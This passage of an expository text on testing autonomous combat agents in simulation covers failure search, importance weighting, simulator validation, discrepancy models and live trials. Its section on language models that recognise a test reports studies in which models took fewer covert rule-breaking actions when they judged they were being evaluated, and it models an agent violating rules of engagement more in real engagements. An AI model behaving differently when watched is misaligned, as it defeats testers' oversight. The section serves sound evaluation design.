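Suppose a tester has 200 runs, and the search has pointed to a suspect region with a probability of 0.001 under the operational distribution. The tester makes 150 runs in that region, and the agent fails 60 of them. The tester draws the other 50 runs independently from the operational distribution outside the region, and the agent passes them all.

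The agent failed 60 of 200 runs, or 30 per cent. If the tester had made 20 runs in the region and 180 outside it, with the same failure rate in each area, the agent would have failed 8, or 4 per cent. The agent is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the test plan.

A better calculation treats the two parts separately. If the 150 runs represent the region fairly, the agent fails there 40 per cent of the time, and the region contributes 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 to the failure probability. If the search chose those runs, 40 per cent is probably too high, but that hardly matters in this example because the region would contribute only 0.001 even if the agent failed there every time.

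Outside the region, the agent passed all 50 runs, but its failure rate there could still be well above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of 50 passes in a row is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when f is 0.058. The usual shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent runs without a failure, which is 0.06 for 50 runs.

The failure the search found therefore contributes about 0.0004 to the failure probability, while unseen failures could contribute 150 times as much. With 180 runs outside the region, the upper limit on that contribution would have been 0.017, so the alternative plan would have estimated the failure probability much better. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would take about 3,000 passes in a row, or more than eight days on one machine at four minutes a run.

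The rule of three assumes that each run is a new draw from the operational distribution, with a new seed, so ten repeats of five scenarios don't count as 50 draws. The tester also has to fix the edge of the suspect region before making the runs outside it. If one of 50 outside runs fails and the tester then enlarges the region to include it, the reported count of zero failures is wrong. The correct count is one failure in 50, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.09.

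### Importance weighting

Importance weighting extends this calculation to test plans that favour some scenarios over others. If p(x) is the operational probability of a scenario and q(x) is the probability that the plan selects it, then:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

In the example, three quarters of the runs are in a region with an operational probability of 0.001, so each run there has a weight of 0.001/0.75 = 0.0013. Each run outside has a weight of 0.999/0.25, or almost 4. The weights of the 60 failures add up to 0.08, and dividing by the 200 runs gives 0.0004 again. A single failure outside the region would have added 0.02 to the estimate, 50 times as much as all 60 failures inside it.

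Very large weights make an estimate unstable, but the random draws that Yang and colleagues mix into their tests limit the weights. If a share ε of the tests comes from the operational distribution, every scenario has a q(x) of at least εp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε, or 5 when ε = 0.2. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sets no such limit, because in each round it picks the scenario with the best acquisition value and no other scenario can be selected. A tester who wants to weight the results has to choose at least some scenarios at random, with known probabilities.

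Weighting can also produce misleading error bars. A standard variance formula, which Moss and colleagues use for systems whose results vary by chance, gives a 99 per cent interval of about 0.0002 to 0.0006 in the example. Yet the 50 passes outside the region are compatible with a failure probability near 0.06. The interval misses this possibility because the formula measures only how much the weighted results vary, and a kind of failure that never occurred adds nothing to that variation. Testers should therefore report the rule-of-three limit alongside the interval.

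### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues combine a surrogate with weighting in a method called Bayesian safety validation. Its surrogate predicts f(x), the chance of failure at each setting, with uncertainty σ(x). In every round, three rules each choose one run:

- **Exploration** picks the largest σ(x) × p(x)ʷ.
- **Boundary refinement** picks the largest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)ʷ. The term f(x)(1 − f(x)) peaks where success and failure are equally likely.
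- **Failure sampling** draws a scenario at random from the predicted failure region, favouring scenarios that are likely in operation.

The exponent w shrinks as the search goes on, so exploration and boundary refinement start with likely scenarios and spread to unlikely ones. If the system always gives the same result for the same input, the method ends by evaluating the surrogate on a fine grid and adding up the operational probabilities of all predicted failures.

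The team tested the three rules on a problem with two separate square failure regions, using 90 runs and five random seeds:

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling found by far the most failures but estimated their probability poorly. Exploration found few failures but estimated their probability almost as well as all three rules combined. A tester who judges a search by how many failures it finds could easily choose the wrong one for estimating that probability.

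With 999 runs, the full method's errors on three test problems were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. The best of four non-adaptive sampling plans had errors of 26, 17 and 0.3 per cent, so the full method's advantage was much smaller on the third problem. Each problem had only two parameters, and a fine grid would be impractical with ten.

The team then applied the method to the neural network that detects runways, varying the glide slope and the distance to the runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, but the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. At that rate, 999 random draws from the operational distribution would produce about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but the true value is unknown, and the estimate could have settled just as quickly if the surrogate had missed a failure region.

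In a separate test, a simulated agent that has to find its position before stopping failed in about 9 per cent of the search's runs, compared with 0.041 per cent of random ones. At that lower rate, 999 random runs would have about a 66 per cent chance of containing no failure. Moss warns in his earlier thesis that a simple random search may estimate the probability of a rare failure as zero.

These are good results for the method, but they don't restore the convergence guarantee. The surrogate uses a Matérn 1/2 kernel, which allows very rough functions. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that their theorem for random functions over continuous ranges fails for that kernel. The case for Bayesian safety validation therefore rests on its test results, which don't yet include combat.

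### Who supplies the operational distribution

All these estimates require the operational distribution, and Moss and colleagues say theirs depends largely on the one they chose. They assumed that glide slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a detector failed only above 4.5 degrees, its failure probability would be 0.0013 under that assumption but 0.0062 with a standard deviation of 0.6. For aircraft on approach, flight records could show which figure is closer.

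Nobody can estimate the distribution from data for a war that hasn't been fought. In the United States, the service that will use a system describes its expected missions and operating conditions, and intelligence organisations assess the threat. Their documents may describe the expected kinds of mission and the enemy's weapons, but they don't give a probability for each combination of starting range, altitude and sensor error. An analyst has to estimate those probabilities using expert judgement, exercises, war games or campaign models. The analyst's choices can change the answer more than hundreds of extra runs would, so the agent's developer shouldn't make them.

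The distribution also depends on the agent, because commanders may keep it away from situations it handles badly and opponents may try to create those situations. If the suspect region in the example accounted for 20 per cent of engagements instead of 0.1 per cent, its contribution would rise from 0.0004 to 0.08. If an opponent could force every fight into the region, the agent would fail 40 per cent of the time.

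Testers can calculate the failure probability under several distributions and publish the range. With a surrogate, this takes no new simulation runs, although the predictions remain unreliable where the search made few runs. The upper limit for unseen failures outside the region also has to change. If a new distribution makes no scenario there more than three times as likely, the limit can rise from 0.06 to as much as 0.18.

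The 40 per cent failure rate inside the region depends much less on these choices. Calculating it still requires an assumption about which scenarios in the region are more common, but not about how often fights take place there. A tester can report the rate with a description of the region, so that commanders can judge how likely an opponent is to bring about such a fight.

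## Whether the simulator stands in for a real engagement

An agent that loses 40 per cent of its simulated fights in a suspect region may lose 10 per cent of real fights there, or 80 per cent. All the failure rates calculated so far describe the agent inside the simulator, and further runs only make them more precise. How far the rates apply to real fights depends on how well the simulator represents the scenarios concerned. This is hard to check because real fights are rare, dangerous and poorly recorded.

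### Verification, validation and accreditation

US defence rules separate the correctness of a simulator's code from its resemblance to the world, and both of these from the official decision to use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction for all the US armed services, gives definitions that amount to the following:

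- **Verification** is the process of determining whether a simulator matches its developer's design and specifications.
- **Validation** is the process of determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use.
- **Accreditation** is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Suppose a simulator calculates how air resistance slows a missile. If a programmer miscopies a formula from the design, verification should catch the mistake. But if the design uses the same air density at every altitude, a simulator that follows it exactly passes verification and still gives the wrong missile range at 12,000 metres. The simulator could be valid for fights that stay close to the ground.

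For this reason the instruction ties accreditation to a written statement of the intended use, which must cover the class of problem, how people will apply the simulator, and the kind of output they will take from it. An air force's accreditation of a simulator for training pilots does not extend to finding an agent's failures.

If the simulator makes every missile 10 per cent too fast, a study comparing two aircraft that carry the same missile may still rank them correctly. But a failure search may return a fight that the agent loses only because of the missiles' extra speed.

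A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), has more detailed rules for simulations that replace live data in official tests. Testers have to list the conditions they will validate and any they leave out that could change the results. They may not validate a simulator with the data they used to build or fit it. If engineers adjust a missile model until it matches ten test firings, its agreement with those firings is no evidence that the model is right, so they need new firings to validate it.

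Where live data are missing, testers can sometimes extrapolate from physical laws. They can also study how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. Under the manual, though, a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for those conditions.

These rules are hard to apply to a failure search. Testers are supposed to match the conditions of live trials and simulated runs so that they can compare the two. But a search chooses its scenarios as it goes and often picks extreme combinations of parameters that nobody has flown, so the worst scenario it returns may well be one of the least validated.

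### Which parts of a simulator testers can check

When live trials are few, testers can break a simulator into parts and validate each one, along with the connections between them. Some parts are much easier to check than others. The grades below are a judgement, not an official scale.

| Part of the simulator | What testers can compare it with | How well they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight physics | Wind-tunnel data, flight records, physical laws | Well, near the speeds and altitudes tested |
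| Sensors | Trials against known targets | Fairly well in clear conditions, less well in dust, clutter or bad weather |
| Electronic interference | Jamming trials, intelligence about enemy equipment | Poorly, because the enemy keeps its equipment and methods secret |
| Friendly operators | Exercises, recorded simulator sessions | Poorly, because exercises don't reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat |
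| Enemy tactics | Intelligence, past battles, war games | Very poorly, because the enemy can change them |

Engineers can use physical laws to predict how an aircraft will turn at an altitude where nobody has flown it, but they have no comparable law for how a pilot will react to a missile warning. The Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority on whether US simulations represent foreign forces correctly. Its analysts may know which radar an enemy fighter carries, but they can't run a trial to see how the fighter's pilot would respond to an agent that nobody has fought before.

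Live jamming trials can also be hard to interpret. In UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused*, an account of a drone trial in Alaska, one observer says it was hard to tell the effects of jamming from those of software bugs without analysing the data.

A simulator may not be accurate enough as a whole even if each of its parts is accurate enough on its own. For example, a one-second error in detection time might be acceptable in a radar model, but it can decide who shoots first in a dogfight.

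A tester can use the grades to decide how far to trust a simulated failure. If the agent still loses with the jamming off and the opponent's tactics varied, the failure depends mainly on flight physics and sensors and is more likely to occur in reality. If the agent loses only to one scripted manoeuvre, the tester needs to ask whether a real opponent could and would fly it.

### The "base of sand" critique

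Critics have complained for decades that combat models have too little evidence behind them. Davis and Blumenthal made this complaint about many of these models in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 paper for the US research organisation RAND. They wrote as insiders, after a workshop of scientists who had all built and used military models.

They mainly complain that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about computers and networks for war games but showed little interest in whether the models were right. Organisations often accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. Sponsors also tended to prefer more detail, which added parameters whose values nobody knew well. Some models then predicted loss rates far higher than any on record.

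Models of ground combat typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to fixed patterns in the input data. Officers in some war games wrongly concluded that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the model understated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. Because of this flaw, a failure search in such a model might report that an agent loses whenever it attacks with equal numbers.

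The models also gave conflicting results. When NATO considered deep cuts in 1989, estimates of the smallest force that could still cover its front ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The analysts who presented these estimates did not at first acknowledge the inconsistency.

Some readers of an early draft objected that it left out the people who were already fixing these problems. Davis and Blumenthal acknowledged many successes but kept their overall judgement. They also criticised both sides of a 1987 exchange between the military historian Trevor Dupuy and Walter Hollis, who defended the Pentagon's models. They thought some of Dupuy's criticisms were wrong and some of Hollis's answers were too optimistic.

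Davis and Blumenthal attribute another defence to the best users of models: results depend more on the analysts than on the model. A small team that knows a model's limits can work around them. But Davis and Blumenthal point out that this protection weakens when people use a model as a black box that they had no part in building. An automated search weakens it further, because it can run hundreds of scenarios without anyone checking that each is within the model's limits.

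The paper covers models of battles from the battalion up to a whole theatre of war, and leaves out engineering models. A simulated fight between two aircraft relies much more on flight physics and radar performance, which engineers can measure. The critique therefore has less force for those parts of the simulation, although it still applies to the simulated opponent.

The dispute continues. In 2018 three US Army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, published an article partly to rebut a post on the subject by The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles. The institute also argues that a US Army war game calculates casualties by methods that have failed to reproduce real outcomes. The institute is not neutral, because it develops its own combat models from historical data.

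### Checks against past battles

Analysts can compare a model's results with the outcomes of past battles. According to Davis and Blumenthal, the simple ratio of the two sides' forces has had no relationship to the outcome of battles. The data make sense only after a model adjusts for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. But analysts may not know the values of some of these factors until the battle is over, so a model can describe past battles well and still predict new ones badly.

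Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested a common type of model in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004). Lanchester equations calculate each side's losses from the sizes of the two forces. In the best-known version, losses are proportional to the number of opponents:

A's losses per day = b × size of B

B's losses per day = a × size of A

Here a and b measure how effective each side's fighters are. Lucas and Turkes fitted several versions to daily records of the two Second World War battles. None of the basic versions fitted particularly well, and many different ones fitted about equally well. So we can't tell from records like these which version to use, even though the versions may give different predictions for a new battle.

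The Dupuy Institute reports that Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, noted that nobody had found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Most combat models also include some calculation of when enemy action makes a unit stop attacking or defending, but the institute knows of only two studies of this since 1954.

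A fight between a few aircraft is simpler than a battle, but each real fight happens only once. A single result can't refute a simulator that gave the winning side a 30 per cent chance of winning. A tester would need about 85 comparable real fights to distinguish a real win rate of 0.65 from a simulated rate of 0.50, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Autonomous fighters have no public combat record of that size.

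### The discrepancy model

Statisticians have a standard way of allowing for an imperfect simulator, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001:

reality(x) = ρ × simulator(x) + δ(x)

Here simulator(x) is the average simulated result in scenario x, such as a win rate, and reality(x) is the average result in real fights. The scale factor ρ is the same for every scenario. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference that remains after scaling, and it can vary between scenarios. With ρ = 0.9 and δ(x) = −0.05, a simulated win rate of 0.50 corresponds to a real one of 0.40.

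A few live trials may not be enough to separate the scale factor ρ from the discrepancy. If a scenario has a simulated win rate of 0.50 and a real rate of 0.40, ρ could be 0.8 with no discrepancy, or 1 with a discrepancy of −0.10. In another scenario with a simulated rate of 0.90, the real rate would be 0.72 under the first explanation and 0.80 under the second, assuming the discrepancy is constant.

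Testers therefore treat δ as uncertain and can represent it with a Gaussian process, as they do the score in a search. Live trials at a starting range of 40 kilometres may then provide little information about the simulator's error at 10 kilometres.

Suppose the agent wins 35 per cent of its simulated fights in scenario A and 50 per cent in scenario B, so the tester ranks A as worse. Let ρ = 1, and let the two discrepancies be independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected gap between the real win rates is 0.15, and the standard deviation of that gap is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.212. The chance that B is really the worse scenario is:

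P(reversed order) = Φ(−0.15 / 0.212) = Φ(−0.707) ≈ 0.24

More simulation runs would not help. With 10,000 runs of each scenario, the tester would know the simulated win rates to within about 1 percentage point, but the chance of a reversed order would still be about 24 per cent. The Department of Defense manual likewise distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which more samples can reduce, from systematic uncertainty, which does not depend on the number of samples.

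In this example, even an unlimited number of simulated fights would estimate the real win rate only about as precisely as ten live fights. If the real win rate is near 0.35, the share of wins in ten live fights has a standard deviation of about 0.15, the same as the discrepancy.

The result also depends on the discrepancies being independent. If the agent faces the same missile in both scenarios and the simulator exaggerates the missile's range, both simulated win rates are probably too low. With a correlation of 0.8 between the discrepancies, the chance of a reversed order falls to about 6 per cent. A simulator can therefore be good enough to rank similar scenarios while giving the wrong failure rate for all of them.

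The figure of 0.15 is invented. A tester would have to estimate the actual value from live trials or, if there are none, from expert judgement. The same formula can relate a fast simulator to a more detailed one, but it then measures only the difference between the two models.

### Why searches find simulator faults

Setting ρ to 1 is reasonable when someone has picked the two scenarios in advance and has no reason to think the simulator is biased. But a search picks the lowest score out of many, and a score can be low because the agent is weak in that scenario or because the simulator is wrong there.

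Suppose the real win rates in 100 scenarios vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The simulated rates then have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the lowest simulated rate will average about 0.17. The real win rate in that scenario will average about 0.43, because about half of the gap between 0.70 and 0.17 is simulator error. This corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and an average δ of 0.35 in the discrepancy formula.

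The agent is weaker than usual in that scenario, but the simulator greatly exaggerates the weakness. Bad luck also exaggerates the worst result of a noisy search. Rerunning the scenario with new random seeds corrects for bad luck but not for a simulator fault, which recurs in every run.

Programming errors can produce far larger distortions. OptTek's *Stress Testing to Harden Simulation Models and Uncover “Brittle” Behavior*, an undated case study, describes a search for large miss distances in conditions where an interceptor model should have performed well. The search found abrupt, physically unrealistic jumps in the model's behaviour. Developers then corrected the model's logic.

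The company says the corrected model mimics real behaviour across its entire engagement zone, but the case study includes no comparison with live firings. The case study's more modest claim, that the search found faults in the model, is easy to believe. A tester looking for an agent's weaknesses could find the same kind of model fault and blame the agent for it.

Before reporting a failure, the tester should replay the fight and look for impossible accelerations or objects that pass through terrain. The tester can also rerun the fight with the simulator's time step halved. If the agent then wins comfortably, the defeat probably came from the way the simulator calculates movement.

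Simulator faults can also hide an agent's weaknesses. A reinforcement-learning agent may practise for millions of fights in the same simulator that testers later use. If a fault makes a poor tactic win, training will favour that tactic, and the agent will win with it again in testing. Testers need a live trial or a simulator without that fault to expose the problem.

### Causes the simulator leaves out

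A search can't find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. If an engagement simulation doesn't model temperature, the agent's computer will never overheat in it, whatever parameter values the search tries. The simulation may differ greatly from a real engagement on a hot day, but you couldn't tell this from the simulated results.

Live trials can reveal such causes, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some autonomous systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They also want testers to look for unexpected behaviour among agents in both live and simulated settings, since agents that work well alone may interact badly.

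### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

The best-known attempt to move a combat agent from simulation to reality began with the AlphaDogfight Trials. In August 2020 an agent built by Heron Systems, a small US company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated gunfights, but the conditions favoured the agent. It received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real sensor would not provide. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which US pilots are not allowed to practise in training because of the risk of collision.

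DARPA and the US Air Force then moved agents to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. After the first flights under AI control, in December 2022, DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, though DARPA did not reveal who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

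These flights are good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can control a real fighter close to another aircraft. The public accounts give no live win rate, so they can't show whether the agent's simulated win rate carries over. The software also changed so much that a failure search on an early version would probably have needed repeating.

In May and June 2025 Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence software company, flew a Gripen E fighter with an agent that manoeuvred the aircraft in practice fights at missile range and told the pilot when to fire. In the last of three flights, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Early in 2026 the US Air Force began flying mission software from outside suppliers on two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The announcements report successful flights but not the paired live and simulated results a tester would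 need to estimate ρ and δ.

The underwater trials at Keyport are more informative on this point, although the vehicle had no opponent. The team had simulated every scenario beforehand, so it could see that two of the five performance boundaries were in the wrong place.

### The Mojave exercise

In July 2026 the US Army and its allies tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. The ten-day exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, set the 4th Infantry Division against a unit that plays the enemy. *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports a peak temperature of 50.5°C, citing The Telegraph.

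DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), which draws on interviews with soldiers at the site, reports that some drones overheated or lost their connection behind ridges. High winds and competing radio signals also reduced how far soldiers could fly them, and simulated enemy jamming disrupted video feeds. One soldier had flown his drone to less than half the range its maker lists, partly because of the environment and partly because the drones shared the airspace with other aircraft. This limited soldiers' flying time, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances.

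The Wall Street Journal also described the problems, which included overheated servers, batteries that would not recharge, and soldiers wrapping antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water, according to a summary of its article by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. The summary also says that American AI systems proved incapable of fighting.

That conclusion goes too far. Soldiers flew the drones and chose what to strike, and Minval itself notes that the drones were not fully autonomous, so the exercise barely tested decision agents. Some equipment also did well, including a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone that worked by day and night. Military leaders considered the army's new command network effective, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

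It is also hard to tell what caused each failure. The division kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. DefenseScoop reports that this made it hard for companies to distinguish operator error from malfunction, and that one company complained that the operators had received very little training.

The exercise is most useful to a failure search for showing which parameters a simulation may lack. A drone with an overheated battery may never reach the point where the simulated fight begins. An agent that loses its link behind a hill may have to continue without new orders or target information. A tester can search over temperature, wind and link quality if the simulator represents their effects, and can add those effects if it doesn't. The size of the discrepancy between the simulation and the exercise is unknown, because the public accounts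 include no simulated predictions for the same flights.

The exercise also differed from simulation in having a human enemy. A British brigadier found it more demanding than a scripted simulation because the opposing force could act freely, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Enemy tactics are also the hardest part of a simulator for testers to validate.

### Language models that recognise a test

A language-model agent may behave differently in a simulator than in a real engagement because it recognises that it is in a simulation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.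 The human baseline was 92 per cent.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what the agent does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested, and experiments that altered this awareness indicated that it partly caused the reduction.

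Neither study involved combat, and both used models that developers have since replaced. But the effect could be large enough to mislead a tester. Suppose an agent breaks a rule of engagement in 1 per cent of the fights it takes for tests and 10 per cent of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80 per cent of simulated fights as tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real ones for tests, the rates are:

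simulated: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

real: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

Even if the simulator's physics were perfect, the tester would underestimate the rate of violations by a factor of more than three. The tester could also overestimate the rate, if an agent that classifies a fight as a game accepts risks that it would avoid in reality.

A failure search could make the agent more likely to recognise the simulation, because extreme scenarios tend to look artificial. Perfectly round coordinates or an order that no commander would write may be enough of a clue. The tester can make the realism of the messages a scenario parameter. If the agent breaks more rules when its orders resemble real radio traffic, the search will then tend to move towards realistic orders.

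After each run, the tester can also ask the agent whether it thought the fight was a test, then compare its behaviour in the runs where it said yes with those where it said no. The answers may be wrong, and the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. Feeding the agent recorded messages and sensor data from a live exercise removes some of the artificial clues, but a recording can't respond to the agent's decisions, so this works only for the first few moves of a fight.

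## From simulation results to claims about a fielded system

A fielded system is the agent with its real hardware, sensors, communications and operators, as issued to a force. If the agent loses a simulated fight in 40 per cent of fresh runs, the tester should try to reproduce the defeat in conditions increasingly close to real use before claiming that the fielded system has this weakness.

| Where the tester repeats the scenario | What a repeat of the failure makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
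|---|---|---|
| Same simulator, new random seeds | Bad luck | The simulator |
| A more detailed simulator | A shortcut in the first simulator | Anything the two simulators share |
| The agent's own computer and radios, fed with simulated sensor data | A difference between the tested software and the installed software | Simulated sensors, weather and motion |
| A live trial | Errors in simulated flight and sensing | Simulated weapons, and a friendly crew playing the enemy |

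Hardware can also cause new failures. A simulator may pause while the agent chooses an action, but a real aircraft keeps flying. If the agent's computer takes half a second longer than the simulator assumed, an opponent closing at 600 metres per second is 300 metres nearer when the agent acts.

### False alarms and lost failures

Suppose a search returns 100 suspected failures, of which 40 are real weaknesses and 60 are false alarms caused by simulator faults. A more detailed simulator reproduces 90 per cent of the real weaknesses and 30 per cent of the false alarms, which leaves 36 and 18. A hardware test then reproduces 90 per cent of the remaining real weaknesses and 20 per cent of the remaining false alarms. That leaves about 32 real weaknesses and 4 false alarms, so about nine in ten of the remaining failures are real.

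The tester has also discarded about eight real weaknesses. The hardware test may help less than these figures suggest. If all 18 false alarms come from a missile model that the hardware test also uses, the test removes none of them, and only 64 per cent of the remaining suspects are real, a slightly smaller share than before the test.

No step can add a failure that the first simulator could not produce, such as the overheating in the Mojave exercise. Some live trials should therefore use ordinary scenarios that the search did not pick.

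Live trials confirm common failures much more easily than they rule them out. If the real failure rate in a scenario is 40 per cent, six live runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. If the real rate is 10 per cent, the chance is 47 per cent. A system that passes all six could still have a failure rate of up to 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. When a live run fails, the tester should compare the events with the simulated ones, because an unrelated fault, such as a loose cable, may have caused the failure.

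### Cheap runs as a guide to expensive ones

Multi-fidelity search uses many runs of a fast, simple simulator to decide which runs to make in a slow, detailed one. Its value depends on how well the simple simulator's scores predict the detailed simulator's scores. Let r be the correlation between the two across scenarios. If the scores are jointly normal, a simple run removes a fraction r² of the variance in the tester's prediction of the detailed score, while a noise-free detailed run removes all of it. If a simple run takes a fraction c of the time of a detailed one, it therefore removes more variance per minute whenever r² is greater than c.

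With a correlation of 0.5, a 12-second run removes 25 per cent of the variance in 5 per cent of the time a four-minute run takes, but repeating the short run can't remove the other 75 per cent.

Two simulators' scores can also correlate highly overall but be unrelated in the scenarios that matter. Suppose the scores are identical in 95 per cent of scenarios and unrelated in the rest, with the same average and spread throughout. The overall correlation is 0.95, but in the other 5 per cent of scenarios the faster simulator's scores don't predict the slower one's. If those are the scenarios with heavy jamming, the faster simulator doesn't help a search for failures under jamming.

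Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, rely on a narrower assumption. They need each failure in the detailed simulator to resemble some failure in the cheap one, even if the scores disagree elsewhere. Their method has four steps:

1. Use adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator to find a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.
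2. Replay that sequence in the detailed simulator and start a reinforcement learner ten time steps before the end, where it has only a short way to go to reach a failure.
3. Each time the learner finds a failure, move its starting point four steps earlier, until it starts from the beginning.
4. If the learner uses up its allowance of training at one starting point, move earlier anyway. After five such moves in a row without a failure, reject the sequence as a fault of the cheap simulator.

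The learner can depart from the original sequence, so it can still find a failure that happens slightly differently in the detailed simulator. Rejecting a false alarm is usually quick because the early attempts are short.

The test case was a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table compares how many steps of detailed simulation the method needed to find a collision with and without a failure from a less detailed simulation to guide it.

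| How the cheap simulator differed | Cheap steps | Detailed steps with the guide | Detailed steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter to smooth the sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simple sensor noise instead of simulated laser ranging | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

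The guided searches needed between 5 and 44 per cent as many detailed steps. Whether they saved time overall depends on how long the coarse steps take. In the third case, the search used 112,000 coarse steps to avoid 26,200 detailed ones, so it saves time only if a coarse step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. In the fourth case, it saves time even if both take equally long.

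When the learner started with what it had learned in the low-fidelity simulator, the third figure fell to 2,750 steps. In some other attempts, though, a learner with this head start found no failure, while one that started from scratch did. The team also found a collision in NVIDIA's DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator, in 4,060 steps and ten hours, but didn't run an unguided search there for comparison.

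These results are encouraging, but they come from one road scene with a car that followed a simple driving rule. Each method has a single figure per case, so luck may explain part of the difference. Koren and colleagues also accept that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simpler one. Their search could then be worse at finding those failures, and a failure probability estimated from it might be far too low. In combat, a simpler simulator without jamming would direct the detailed search towards defeats with other causes.

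### Choosing the next test by cost and uncertainty

Testers also have to decide which level to use next. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, present a planner that makes this choice, developed at Purdue University with Pentagon funding. For each requirement, it keeps a probability P that the system meets it in real use, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy:

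H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

The entropy H is 1 when P is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as P approaches 0 or 1. The planner uses Bayesian optimisation to choose a test that reduces H at low cost, updates P by Bayes' rule, and stops when H is below 0.01, which means P is above about 0.9991 or below about 0.0009.

The team tried it on a neural network that detects vehicles in video, in a simulated car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and with a quarter of the view blocked. The planner reduced the cost of testing by 41 per cent, but the presentation does not identify the test plan it was compared with.

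It also gives no figures for how much a pass at a low level should raise P, and those figures depend on how correlated the passes are assumed to be. Suppose a simulator passes a system that meets the requirement 95 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't meet it 50 per cent of the time. Starting from P = 0.5, one pass raises P to 0.66. If the planner treats further passes as independent, 11 in a row bring H below 0.01 and testing stops. But if bad systems pass because the simulated rain is too light, a bad system that passes once will pass every time. The other ten passes then add no information, and P should still be 0.66.

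Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the gap in a companion paper, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*. They call for testers to establish how each model relates to the others and to operational performance. They also want developers to share summaries of their own tests, since the raw data are often proprietary and never reach the government. Both requests seem right. A planner can only be as good as its estimate of how well a simulated pass predicts a real one, and that estimate depends on live trials, which need funding.

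### Repairs that barely change the failure probability

Once a failure is confirmed, developers can change a rule, retrain the agent or forbid its use in those conditions. The effect on the failure probability is simple to write down:

new probability = old probability − share of engagements repaired + share newly broken

Suppose an agent fails in 10 per cent of engagements, and these failures are spread over 200 small failure regions with a probability of 0.05 per cent each. A search finds ten of the regions and the developers repair all ten. The agent now passes every scenario it was known to fail, but its failure probability has only dropped from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If the repairs create four new regions of the same size, the failure probability is 9.7 per cent.

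Now suppose the same 10 per cent failure probability consists of one region with a probability of 8 per cent and 40 small regions that make up the rest. Repairing the large region alone reduces the failure probability to 2 per cent. A list of repaired failures looks much the same in both cases, so the tester can't tell from it which kind of agent they have.

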